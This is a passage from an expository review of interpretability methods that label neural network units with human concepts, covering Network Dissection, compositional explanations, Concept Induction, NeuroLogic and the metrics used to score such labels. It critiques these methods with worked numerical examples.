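*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a vision transformer that correctly classified a complete brain scan as "tumor", but switched to "healthy" when the researchers blacked out irrelevant parts and left the tumour in view. The errors also tended toward "healthy" across many scans, even when the researchers avoided masking the central patches where a tumour was most likely. Dropping the masked patches instead of blacking them out might have helped.

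A lay reader who saw only that hiding a certain region changed "tumor" to "healthy" would conclude that the region contained signs of a tumour. A radiologist could see the tumour in the part left visible and know that the test had failed. Any reader could spot the same failure in a photo of a fox whose ears were still visible. For scans, researchers therefore need an expert both to name the regions and to notice when a masking test has failed.

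Sridhar and colleagues measure missingness bias by comparing how often the network gives each answer with and without masking:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_{c} P_{\text{masked}}(c)\, \ln \frac{P_{\text{masked}}(c)}{P_{\text{clean}}(c)}$$

If the network answers "healthy" for 50% of complete scans and 90% of masked ones, the bias is about 0.37. If the two percentages are equal, it is zero. The proposed remedy, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its final scores $z$ to $Wz + b$. With two possible answers, $W$ and $b$ contain only six numbers in total. MCal fits them so that masked scans get the answer that the network gave for the complete scan. This fitting problem is convex (it has no false optima to get stuck in), so the fitting reliably finds the best correction of this form. On medical images, text and tables, MCal often matched or beat methods that retrain or redesign the network.

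This correction has two weaknesses when used to repair masking tests on predicates. It adjusts only the final scores, so a hidden predicate would need its own correction. More seriously, random masks sometimes cover the tumour, and "healthy" is then a sensible answer for the visible part of the image. The measure still counts that change as bias, which the correction is meant to reduce. Fitting a correction to a predicate in this way would push the predicate to stay true whatever was hidden, which works against the purpose of the test.

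Other kinds of data are as easy to mask as images, but the masked parts are even harder to name. A program can blank out letters 412 to 430 of a DNA sequence, a stretch of a protein, or half a second of a vibration sensor's trace, and report that a predicate turned off. This tells most people only where the relevant part is. Specialists sometimes have a name for that part, as biologists do for the contact sites in promoters and cardiologists do for each wave of a heartbeat. But even the engineer who maintains a particular pump may have no name for its vibrations.

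## Matching a predicate to a prepared list of concepts

Someone who looks at a row of cut-out regions can describe what they share in any words at all, and another person may describe them differently. Matching methods give that step to a program. Researchers prepare a list of concepts and a set of inputs on which people have marked where each concept occurs, and the program picks the concept that best fits the predicate:

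$$c^* = \underset{c \in C}{\arg\max}\ \text{sim}_D(p, c)$$

Here $C$ is the vocabulary, $D$ is the probe data (the inputs on which the program observes the unit), and $\text{sim}$ is a score for how well concept $c$ matches predicate $p$ on those inputs. "Arg max" means the concept with the highest score.

The program returns the same answer every time, but people choose the vocabulary, the probe data, the score, and how concepts may be combined. Many of these methods start from a unit instead of a finished predicate, so someone also has to choose a threshold. The program always finds a best match, even if it is a bad one. If the list contains only "sofa" and "lamp", a unit that detects dogs will be labeled as one or the other.

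### Overlap with labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues developed an early version for image networks in *Network Dissection* (2017). They merged several labelled picture collections into one called Broden and tested each unit against 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on a black cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black", but not "left", because they ignored distinctions of position when merging the labels.

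For each unit they set a threshold that only 0.5% of all positions in its activation maps exceed. They enlarged each map to the size of its picture, marked the area $M$ above the threshold, and compared it with the area $L_c$ labelled as concept $c$:

$$\text{IoU}(p, c) = \frac{\sum_x |M(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

This score, intersection over union (IoU), divides the area where the unit is active and the concept is present by the area where at least one of these is true. Suppose a unit is active on 11,000 pixels, and people labelled 14,000 pixels as "dog", of which 5,000 are among the active ones. The two areas together cover 20,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.25. Suppose another 49,000 pixels are labelled "grass", 6,000 of them active. The IoU for grass is 6,000/54,000, or 0.11. "Dog" scores higher, although more of the unit's activity falls on grass, because the unit is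 inactive on most of the grass.

Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for its best concept if the IoU was above 0.04. The cutoff is this low partly because of the activation threshold. If a unit is active on 0.5% of pixels and sky fills 10% of them, its IoU with sky can't exceed 0.05, even if it is active only on sky. At that activation rate, a concept that fills more than 12.5% of the pixels could never pass.

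The threshold also means that the label describes only a unit's strongest activity. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) criticised this kind of explanation as incomplete and proposed finding separate descriptions for several ranges of activation. NeuroLogic chooses the thresholds for its hidden predicates by purity, and a predicate may be true for a third of all inputs. A label that fits the top 0.5% of the same neuron's activity therefore describes a different predicate.

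To check the labels, Bau and colleagues used units of AlexNet, an early image network, that people had already managed to describe. They showed raters the 15 pictures that most strongly activated each unit and asked whether a phrase described most of the highlighted patches. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the program's labels and 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, since Broden had few words for the simple patterns found there. The program labeled one unit "crosswalk", while a person described it as "horizontal lines". Testing the unit on a picture of window blinds would be a good way to choose between these labels, because blinds have horizontal lines but aren't a crosswalk.

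Bau and colleagues also mixed the 256 units of one layer by a random rotation, which leaves the network's answers unchanged if the next layer undoes it. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Locatello and colleagues proved that pictures alone can't distinguish one set of independent factors from a remixed set, but this network's original units fit people's words far better than the random mixtures did. This is good evidence that looking for words for single units isn't hopeless.

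### Combining concepts

A unit may respond to several things, or to one thing only in certain settings. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, therefore let their program join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They could not try every formula, because their 1,105 concepts give over 224 million ways to choose just three, before deciding how to join them. Their program instead used beam search, which kept the ten best formulas at each step and extended only those. Beam search can miss the best formula, and *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) offers a search that is guaranteed to find it.

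In the scene-classification network, the single concept that best matched unit 106 was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts raised the IoU to 0.17. It covered pitches, baseball fields, and volleyball, tennis and badminton courts, and excluded football fields and railings. Someone relying on "bullring" alone would have been badly wrong about when the unit is active.

The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. Some rise was certain, because a program allowed to use ten concepts can still return a formula with one. Even 0.099 is low, since two areas of equal size with that score share only 18% of their pixels.

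Mu and Andreas looked through the ten-concept formulas of 128 units and judged that 88 units (69%) had learned a meaningful combination, while the rest responded to at least some unrelated things. Fifty of the 88 had formulas whose words obviously belong together, and another ten had the form "this but not that", such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The remaining 28 are the most interesting for translation. One had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and Mu and Andreas saw from the pictures that it detects vertical rails. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so the program could only list related objects, and people had to work out what they had in common.

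Mu and Andreas also applied the method to a network that reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The vocabulary consisted of common words, parts of speech and the amount of overlap between the sentences. Unit 870 was active when "man" occurred in the first sentence but not the second, along with a few other conditions, and its activity counted towards "contradiction". In the scene network, answers tended to be more accurate when units with a high IoU were active (a correlation of 0.31), but in the sentence network they tended to be less accurate (−0.60). Mu and Andreas argue that simple conditions on words can't capture real reasoning about sentences, so the units these conditions describe well are the ones that implement shortcuts. Those units may be the ones an auditor most wants to find.

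### Two million classes and a logical search

A longer list of concepts should be less likely to lack the right one. *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026) uses a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. Its method, Concept Induction, takes the hierarchy and sets of positive and negative examples, and searches for a description that it can deduce for the positive examples but not for the negative ones. If somebody has marked a skyscraper in a photo and the hierarchy lists skyscrapers under buildings, the method can deduce that the photo shows a building.

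Dalal and colleagues trained a version of ResNet-50 to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as bathrooms and streets, and studied a late layer with 64 neurons. They ran 1,370 photos through it. For each neuron, the positive examples were the photos that produced at least 80% of its highest activation, and the negative examples were those that produced at most 20%. They left out everything in between. Fourteen neurons were never active, and the program found labels for the other 50 by maximising

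$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{positives that fit} + \text{negatives that do not fit}}{|P| + |N|}$$

They then tested each label on new pictures, which many such studies don't do. They searched Google Images for the label, ran most of the results through the network, and considered the label confirmed if at least 80% of them activated the neuron. Twenty labels passed. On the remaining search results, all of those 20 neurons except the one labeled "building" had significantly higher activations for their own label's pictures than for other labels' pictures.

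These tests also show that coverage was a poor measure of how well a label fit a neuron. All 50 labels had a coverage between 0.961 and 1.000, yet the share of Google pictures that activated the neuron ranged from 0% to 100%. "Paper towels and jar" had a coverage of 0.999 for neuron 60, but none of its pictures activated the neuron. For neuron 1, "crosswalk" scored 0.994 and "bushes" 0.993, although 89% of crosswalk pictures activated it and only 48% of bush pictures did. Coverage is ordinary accuracy, which can be high even for a useless label when one group is much larger than the other. With 10 positive photos and 990 negative ones, a label that fits no photo would score 0.99.

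The confirmation test has a different weakness, because it ignores all pictures except those found with the proposed label. Neuron 43's label is "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a motorway. The neuron was active for 96% of the pictures found with that label, but also for 85% of the pictures found with other labels. Two other labelling methods in the study proposed "highways" and "outdoor urban scene" for the same neuron, and both labels also passed the test.

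Part of the trouble is that the program found labels for strong activation, but the test applied them to any activation above zero. A note in the paper describes the percentages as the share of pictures above 80% of the neuron's highest activation, but elsewhere the paper gives the same numbers as the share with any activation above zero. The second description must be correct, because the figures for higher thresholds are much lower. At a threshold of 40% of the highest activation, only 20% of the other pictures still activated neuron 43, so "central reservation" is a better translation of the stricter predicate than of the looser one.

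Dalal and colleagues use such percentages as error margins. For example, 12.4% of pictures without a buffet push neuron 62 above 20% of its highest activation, so they conclude that "buffet" is wrong in at most about 12.4% of the cases where this happens. This doesn't follow, because the error rate also depends on how common buffets are. If 100 of 10,000 pictures show a buffet, at most 84 of them will push the neuron past that threshold, going by its response to buffet pictures. About 1,225 of the other 9,900 will too, so "buffet" would be wrong for about 94% of the pictures that pass the threshold.

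The vocabulary is also smaller than two million in practice, because most of Wikipedia's classes could never appear in an answer. The program can deduce a class only if the class applies to some object that people marked in the photos, and the program connects those objects to the hierarchy only when the names match exactly.

### A rule set with its labels filled in

Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, put matched labels into complete rules. Their method, NeSyViT, replaces the last layer of a vision transformer with 128 units and trains them so that few are on at once and each is close to fully on or off. A rule learner then writes rules over these units. For photos of bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens it needed only three, which it tries in order:

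1. If "bed" is on, the photo shows a bedroom.
2. Otherwise, if "water cooler, tray, refrigerator, range" is off, it shows a bathroom.
3. Otherwise, if "refrigerator" is on, it shows a kitchen.

The rules classify 99% of test photos correctly. The bathroom rule looks absurd unless it is read after the first one. If bedrooms, kitchens and bathrooms are the only choices, a room with no bed and no kitchen equipment must be a bathroom. If the labels are right, the rules would also classify a photo of a beach as a bathroom. An auditor could learn this from three labelled rules but not from three unit numbers.

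Padalkar and Gupta warn that some of the labels their program gives to units are misleading. For each unit, the program makes heat maps of the relevant areas in the ten photos that activate it most strongly, then picks the labelled object that overlaps them best, measured by average intersection over union (IoU). The "bed" unit does respond to beds, but two others respond to mixtures of features. Training may explain this, since it pushes photos of the same class to activate the same units. A unit could therefore respond to kitchens in general, but the program would label it "refrigerator" because it can only choose among objects that people outlined.

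### Scores that favour broad or narrow concepts

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 scores that researchers use, or could use, to judge a translation. It gives the example of a unit that is active for pets. The probe data are six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active for the dogs and the cat.

| Proposed concept | Share of active pictures that show it | Share of pictures showing it that are active | IoU |
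|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The share of active pictures that show the concept can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", which is too broad. People measure this share whenever they look at a unit's strongest pictures and ask if the label fits, as the raters did for Network Dissection. The share of pictures showing the concept that are active can't distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow. Dalal and colleagues' confirmation test uses that share, so "central reservation" could pass for a neuron that tracks roads. (Oikarinen and colleagues call the first share recall and the second precision. Dalal and colleagues use the two words the other way round.)

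Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests for scores. They start with a unit and its correct concept. In the missing labels test, they remove the concept's label from a random half of the inputs that have it, which makes the concept too narrow. In the extra labels test, they add the label to random other inputs until twice as many have it, which makes it too broad. A usable score should fall both times. They counted how often it fell by more than 0.001, on real units from image and language networks and on simulated ones, and required over 90% in every case. These are some of the results for real units:

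| Score | Falls with missing labels | Falls with extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active inputs with the concept | 98.7% | 0.0% | fails |
| Share of concept inputs that are active | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | fails |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |

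F1 is twice the number of active inputs that have the concept, divided by the number of active inputs plus the number of inputs that have the concept. It always ranks concepts in the same order as IoU. The only other scores that passed were cosine similarity and AUPRC, which is similar to AUC but works better for rare cases.

The failures occur mainly because some predicates are rarely true. Suppose a predicate is true for 20 of 100,000 inputs and a concept matches it exactly. Removing half of the concept's positive labels creates 10 errors, so accuracy falls from 1 to 0.9999. Doubling them creates 20 errors, so accuracy falls to 0.9998. IoU falls to 0.5 in both cases. For units that are active on more than about a tenth of the inputs, nearly all the scores pass the extra labels test. But many units are active far less often, and sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into many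 units, are designed to produce units that are rarely active.

A good scoring method can also become unreliable if the inputs are poorly chosen. To save money, some researchers compute the correlation on only a few of the unit's strongest inputs and a few random ones. With 25 of each, correlation fell in only 60.3% of the extra labels tests, because the wrongly labelled inputs are spread over the whole data set and a sample of 25 seldom contains any.

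Removing labels at random is artificial, but Oikarinen and colleagues got essentially the same results with real broader categories. In another experiment, they took units whose correct translation is known, such as output units trained to recognise a named class, and checked whether each score ranked the correct concept above the wrong ones. Correlation did best, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. IoU and F1 got 0.81, hardly better than the share of inputs with the concept that activate the unit (0.80), a score that had failed the tests. Accuracy got 0.72, and the share of activating inputs that have the concept got 0.67.

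They describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient, and a unit in Mu and Andreas's sentence network shows why. A condition that is always true has an IoU equal to the share of inputs on which the unit is active, so a unit that is active most of the time gets high scores easily. The formula for unit 473 requires a noun in the first sentence and excludes "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the second, a condition that most sentence pairs probably meet. Mu and Andreas labelled this unit "unclear", although it scored 0.586, far above the 0.123 of unit 870, whose response to "man" is easy to understand.

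### Words in tweets

For text, Geng and colleagues kept the prepared list but replaced the similarity score with a masking test. They applied NeuroLogic to DistilBERT, a language network with six layers and 66 million parameters, which somebody had trained to sort about 5,000 tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. Each entry $a$ in their vocabulary combines a keyword with a position, such as "'sad' near the end" or "'lost' after the subject". The translation of a predicate is the set of entries whose removal turns it off:

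$$G(p_j) = \{\, a \in A : p_j(x) = 1 \text{ and } p_j(x \text{ without } a) = 0 \text{ for some tweet } x \,\}$$

A program masks one word at a time and runs the network again. If the predicate turns off, the program assigns the word to the first template that matches its position, such as "near the end", which means the last 20% of the sentence. The program then ranks the entries by how often masking them turned the predicate off, with extra weight for rare words.

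Geng and colleagues did this for the highest-scoring sadness rule in each layer and listed its top 15 entries. The table shows how many of those entries have an openly sad keyword, such as "sad", "depression" or "lost", along with the accuracy of each layer's full set of rules for all four emotions.

| Layer | Accuracy of the rules | Sad keywords among the top 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.92% | 1 |
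| 2 | 43.70% | 0 |
| 3 | 62.84% | 1 |
| 4 | 66.92% | 5 |
| 5 | 78.89% | 8 |
| 6 | 80.58% | 15 |

In the early layers, most of the keywords are function words such as "the", "of" and "when". In the last layer, they are all about sadness. Geng and colleagues interpret this as a shift from sentence structure to emotional content, which agrees with other studies of language networks. The rules from the last layer match the network's accuracy of 80.59%.

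The shift is probably real, but the early translations could simply reflect which words are common. The best predicates in the first two layers have a purity of about 1.2, where 1 is useless, so their thresholds barely separate the emotions. If many tweets lie close to such a threshold, masking almost any word could turn the predicate off, and common words would do so most often. Masking a random word in the same tweets would help to test this. The five purest predicates in layer 2 share the same top five entries, involving "it", "that" and "s", so these entries don't show how the predicates differ.

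Some of the evidence in the later layers is limited. One of the purest predicates in layer 5 has a single listed entry, "heyday" after a verb, which is based on one tweet. The five purest predicates in layer 6 are all for joy, and none of their entries is based on more than three tweets. The sadness predicates have better support. Masking "sad" near the end turned off one layer-6 predicate in 21 of 27 tweets.

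The list for a whole rule also combines the entries for all its predicates. According to the paper's appendix, a word counts if masking it turns off *any* predicate in the rule. A clause with five predicates might therefore have a list of 15 entries, with no indication of which predicate each entry translates.

### What the F1 score measured

Geng and colleagues compared NeuroLogic's sadness words with those in EmoLex, a dictionary that links words to emotions. NeuroLogic's words got an F1 of 0.499 and EmoLex's got 0.297. They don't define this F1, but they describe EmoLex as labeling a tweet sad if it contains any word from its sadness list, so the score presumably compares those labels with the ones people gave the tweets.

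If so, it measures how well a list of words identifies sad tweets, not how well they translate a predicate. A perfect translation of a predicate that is often wrong about sadness would get a low F1, and a list could get a high F1 without matching any predicate in the network. The comparison also favours NeuroLogic, because its words come from a network trained on tweets from this collection, while EmoLex is a general dictionary whose sadness list includes "terrorism" and "feeling". A fairer comparison would use the words that best predict the sadness label in the training tweets, chosen without any network. If those words also got an F1 of about 0.5, we would learn little about DistilBERT from the comparison.

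One could test the translation of each predicate on new tweets by comparing which tweets contain an entry from the predicate's list with which tweets the predicate is true of. F1 would be a suitable score, since it passed both of Oikarinen and colleagues' tests.

An F1 of 0.499 is modest even for finding sad tweets. If the word list flags as many tweets as are really sad, about half of the flagged tweets are sad and about half of the sad tweets go unflagged. The rules over untranslated predicates classified 80.58% of all tweets correctly. Accuracy and F1 aren't directly comparable, but the word list seems to lose much of what the predicates contain.

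### What masking one word can't find

Words can hide each other's effect on a predicate, as the church's tower and door did. If a predicate is true for any tweet that contains "sad" or "lost", masking one word at a time in "so sad and lost today" won't reveal the effect of either, because the other word keeps the predicate true. The table compares this predicate with one that is true only when both words are present.

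| The tweet contains | Words found if either is enough | Words found if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only "sad" | sad | none |
| Only "lost" | lost | none |
| Both | none | sad, lost |

In a collection with all three kinds of tweet, both predicates get the same translation, the set {sad, lost}. The set doesn't include an AND or an OR, so a reader can't tell whether one word is enough. If the two words always occurred together in the collection, the program would find nothing for the first predicate.

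Masking words in pairs would solve this example, and a tweet of 20 words has only 190 pairs. But the predicate might accept any of five words, and there are over a million ways to mask some of the 20. Writing short test tweets that each contain one candidate word takes fewer tests. It would also reveal conditions about absence. If a predicate is true unless the tweet contains "happy", only adding "happy" turns it off, so removing words will never reveal the condition.

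Geng and colleagues conclude that deeper predicates depend less on local syntax and more on whether an important word is present anywhere in the tweet. The shift across layers supports the claim about syntax, but the claim about words is partly a result of the vocabulary, because every possible answer was a word with a position. Suppose a predicate tracks bereavement and is true for "two years today since we buried Dad". The program might return "buried" (after the subject) and "Dad" (near the end), and from other tweets "funeral" and "miss". It could never return "someone has died", because that isn't on the list.

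## How the answer changes with the concept list, the test data and the expert

To find out how much a translation depends on the pictures, the concept list and the people who label them, researchers keep the network fixed, change one of these, and see which neurons get new labels.

### The same neurons on other pictures

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used Network Dissection to label the neurons of a network that sorts photos into 365 kinds of scene. One run used ADE20k, which has 19,733 pictures, and the other used Pascal, which has 10,103. In both runs, 123 neurons passed the usual cutoff, an IoU of 0.04. The table shows seven of them.

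| Neuron | Label on ADE20k (IoU) | Label on Pascal (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | bed (0.151) | bed (0.075) |
| 386 | autobus (0.067) | bus (0.200) |
| 105 | sea (0.106) | water (0.058) |
| 435 | runway (0.071) | airplane (0.189) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | TV (0.086) |

Seven neurons in the full list are labeled "pool table" on ADE20k. On Pascal, those seven have seven different labels: airplane, ceiling, horse, food, bird, motorbike and TV. If "pool table" were a good translation of all seven, they would respond to much the same pictures, and their Pascal labels would presumably be similar too.

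The contents of the pictures explain part of the change. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedrooms tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. Network Dissection also sets each neuron's threshold from the pictures, so switching collections changed the predicates slightly even though the network stayed the same. A predicate from NeuroLogic has a fixed threshold, so its label might change less.

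Ramaswamy and colleagues saw similar changes when they explained the network's answers as weighted sums of concepts. With ADE20k, the main concepts for an ice hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were plaything and road. They also used each collection to find directions in the network's activity for the same 32 concepts. The two directions for a concept had an average similarity of only 0.078, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This is weaker evidence of a difference than it seems, because two directions at right angles can still sort pictures in the same way if the neurons behind them are active together. Testing Pascal's "ceiling" direction on ADE20k's pictures would show whether it sorts them differently from ADE20k's own "ceiling" direction.

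To test how well each collection of pictures suited the network, they retrained the network's final step on that collection to reproduce its original answers. The retrained step matched 75.7% of the answers on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, even though it could use everything in the last layer, including the parts without names. They recommend probe pictures that resemble the training data. But if people will use the network on other pictures, those are probably a better choice, because the translation has to hold there.

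In *Evaluation of Concept Induction in Explainable AI Using Multiple Datasets*, Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler repeated Dalal and colleagues' logical search for labels on five sets of scenes. They confirmed 15, 17, 15, 19 and 7 labels, compared with 19 in the original study. But they trained a new network for each set, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of the pictures. They also report that neuron 22's label changed from "skyscraper" to "bus and autobus" when they retrained on the original ten scenes. Neurons in a newly trained network are numbered arbitrarily, so there is no reason to expect neuron 22 to mean the same thing in both networks.

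The second set of scenes better illustrates how the choice of pictures limits a translation. Nine of its ten scenes are indoors, such as offices, corridors and hotel rooms, and the tenth is snowy mountains. Ten of the 17 confirmed labels are "mountain". In these photos, "mountain", "snow" and "outdoors" are true of nearly the same pictures, so all three fit the neurons about equally well. The confirmation test compares mountain pictures with pictures for the other neurons' labels, many of which show indoor objects such as night tables and billiard tables. Pictures of beaches and city streets would better separate "mountain" from "outdoors".

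### Harmless differences and contradictions

"Autobus" and "bus" are true of the same pictures, so it doesn't matter which one a translator uses. "Sea" and "water" both apply to a beach, but only "water" applies to a river, so the difference is harmless only for someone who doesn't care about rivers. Nearly every picture that shows a pool table or a horse shows only one of them, so "pool table" and "horse" are rarely true of the same picture.

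Ramaswamy and colleagues printed both labels for all 123 neurons, so readers can count the changes of each kind. They report that 60 neurons got very different labels in the main text, but 69 in the appendix, which has the full list. The table uses 69.

| Relation between the two labels | Neurons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | 24 | bed, bed |
| Different word for the same thing | 8 | autobus, bus |
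| One label broader than the other | 10 | sea, water |
| Related in some other way | 12 | runway, airplane |
| Very different | 69 | pool table, horse |

Of the 99 neurons whose label changed, 18 have labels that differ only in wording or level of detail. About 70% have labels that seem to contradict each other (61% if the main text's number is right).

A neuron could respond to both pool tables and horses, in which case each label would be partly right. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked for this, and only 7 of the 69 neurons passed the cutoff for both labels. But the check can miss rare concepts. If a neuron is active on 0.5% of the pixels and pool tables fill 0.01% of them, the IoU can't exceed 0.02, even if the neuron is active on every pool table.

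In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) offer another way to check. They split a unit into parts according to which neurons in the previous layer drive it, and the parts add up exactly to the original activation. If horses and pool tables activated neuron 239 through different neurons, that would be good evidence that the neuron has two meanings. Their method also needs probe pictures, which they say must be chosen in a "task- and user-specific" way.

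Neuron 104 is labeled "cradle" on ADE20k and "bus" on Pascal. Both labels could be examples of something on neither list. The neuron may detect vertical rails, like the unit that Mu and Andreas's program described with cradles, buses and fire escapes.

Some labels are probably poor matches. "Tent" barely passed the cutoff for neuron 257, while "bus" scored 0.279. But whichever explanation is right for a given neuron, a single label would mislead readers. Someone who reads "pool table" beside neuron 239 will not expect a photo of a horse to activate it.

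### The same neurons with other words

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) lets the user type in any list of concepts. A segmentation model that works from text outlines each concept wherever it occurs in the pictures. A program then finds the formula of up to three concepts that best overlaps the neuron's activity.

They first tested whether it matters who draws the outlines. Using a scene network, the pictures in ADE20k and ADE20k's own list of concepts, they compared explanations based on human outlines with explanations based on the model's outlines. Across five ranges of activation, from weakest to strongest, the two sets shared 86%, 91%, 82%, 70% and 56% of their concepts. The agreement for weak activation means little, because the program uses a few standard formulas when nothing fits. For the strongest activation, almost half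 of the concepts changed although the list was the same.

La Rosa and Gilpin sorted these changes by how the concepts were related:

- 4% of all concepts differed only in level of detail, so that a broader word covered both.
- 8% appeared together in more than 75% of the pictures that activated the neuron.
- 17% appeared together in more than half of them.
- 19% appeared together less often or never.

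These add up to 48% rather than the 44% that the overlap implies, so the breakdown is approximate. La Rosa and Gilpin treat both the 4% and the 8% as differences in level of detail. But the 8% includes "traffic light" and "road", which often appear in the same picture but mean different things, and anyone checking a driving system would want to know which one the neuron responds to. If only the 4% counts as harmless, that is about one changed concept in twelve. This is probably too low, because the dictionary they used to find broader words lacks some links, such as one between "cushion" and "pillow".

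Changing the list can also give one neuron several correct labels. La Rosa and Gilpin applied their method to a network that identifies bird species. When the list contained species, colours and shapes, the labels for neuron 19 were particular species and birds of certain colours. When the list contained only bird parts, the labels were specific parts of those same birds. A combined list gave the highest IoU. These descriptions are compatible, and which is more useful depends on whether the reader wants to know which birds activate the neuron or which parts of those birds are involved.

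In the scene network, by contrast, the standard list had no good word for neuron 1. Its label was "trade name" (with synonyms such as "brand"), with an IoU of 0.093. La Rosa and Gilpin looked at the pictures, thought the neuron responded to shops or shop windows, and added those concepts to the list. The new formula included them and had a higher IoU.

One argument for letting users suggest words is that a bad one can't spoil an explanation, because the program drops any concept that fits less well than the existing ones. This is mostly right, but the segmentation model assigns each pixel to only one concept in a list, so adding "shop window" can take pixels away from "window" and change the scores of every neuron labelled "window". Also, if people choose a new word by looking at a neuron's pictures and then score it on the same pictures, the score will favour the new word. Scoring it on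 new pictures would avoid this.

### How long the list has to be

Longer lists leave out fewer concepts, but they can still leave out most of them. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) measured this for language models with 2,400 fill-in-the-blank items. A list of 38,400 concepts contained the right one for only 25.7% of the items. When the list did contain it, the method ranked it in its top ten 77% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. The method therefore succeeded on about 20% to 23% of all items, and it failed mostly because the right concept wasn't on the list. The 25.7% figure counts only exact wording, so a list with only a synonym of the right answer would count as a miss.

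For image classification, a few thousand concepts may be enough to reproduce most answers. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) studied CLIP, a model that places pictures and texts in a shared space and classifies each picture by its closest text. With 250 randomly chosen concepts, the explanations matched CLIP's answer for 69% of pictures. This rose to 89% with 1,000 concepts and 92% with 2,000, but only to 93% with the full list of 4,751. Matching a network's final answers is easier than translating every hidden predicate, since a list can reproduce most answers and still have no word for many of the units.

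Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, proposed a test that doesn't require anyone to know the right concepts. They erase every listed concept from the network's activity and see whether the prediction changes. If it usually stays the same, the network must be using something that the list leaves out. The test measures

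$$\alpha = \frac{\text{number of pictures whose prediction changes after the erasure}}{\text{number of pictures}}$$

and the analyst decides how high $\alpha$ has to be. The same test would work for a hidden predicate, by checking whether it turns off.

To erase concepts, Canizales and colleagues map the network's activity into CLIP's space, where each concept has a direction, and map the result back. Let $z$ be a picture's position in that space and let the columns of the matrix $C$ be the concepts' directions. One of their methods replaces $z$ with

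$$r = z - C\,(C^{\top}C)^{+}\,C^{\top}z$$

where $+$ marks a pseudoinverse, which does the job of an inverse even when some directions overlap completely. The formula removes everything in $z$ that lies along any combination of the listed directions.

A list that fails this test is too short, but a long list can pass without containing the right words. CLIP's space has 512 dimensions, so any 512 concepts with independent directions span the whole space. Erasing them gives $r = 0$ for every picture, so the network gives every picture the same answer. A list of 512 cooking terms could therefore pass the test for a network that tells ships from trucks. The choice of words does matter for shorter lists. Canizales and colleagues got higher values of $\alpha$ when they chose the concepts with the strongest average activation than when they chose the most frequent words. A comparison with random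 words would show how much of $\alpha$ is due to list length alone.

The lists of 150 to 300 concepts were narrowed down from about 13,000 words in picture captions, but some of the resulting explanations were still strange. One of the most widely applicable explanations for CLIP's correct "ship" answers combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". For fields of annual crops, "fairy" and "coal" were each among the top five.

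Longer lists also take more computing time, because the program has to test combinations. A list of 300 concepts has 44,850 pairs, while one of 1,500 has over 1.1 million, and each pair requires another erasure and prediction. Canizales and colleagues limited their exhaustive search to pairs and stopped any search after ten hours.

Each added concept must also be one the network could plausibly have learned. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise concepts from a network's activity, and scored them by how well they ranked pictures with the concept above pictures without it. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, compared with 37.5% for the scenes those concepts are used to explain. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while "toilet" scored 39.9%, "shower" 18.8% and "bathtub" 11.1%. They conclude that a network may not recognise a bathroom by first recognising its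 fittings. The comparison somewhat favours the scenes, because a whole network had trained on them, while the concepts got only a simple classifier and sometimes little more than ten examples. The results are still a good reason to check that a network can detect a concept before using it in an explanation.

### How many concepts a reader can handle

A long concept list can still produce short explanations, because a program can choose from thousands of concepts and return three. To study how many concepts people can use in a single set of explanations, Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people online to mark which concepts appeared in a photo and then guess which of four scenes the network had chosen.

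| Explanation | Concepts in the photo that people found | Median time per photo | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
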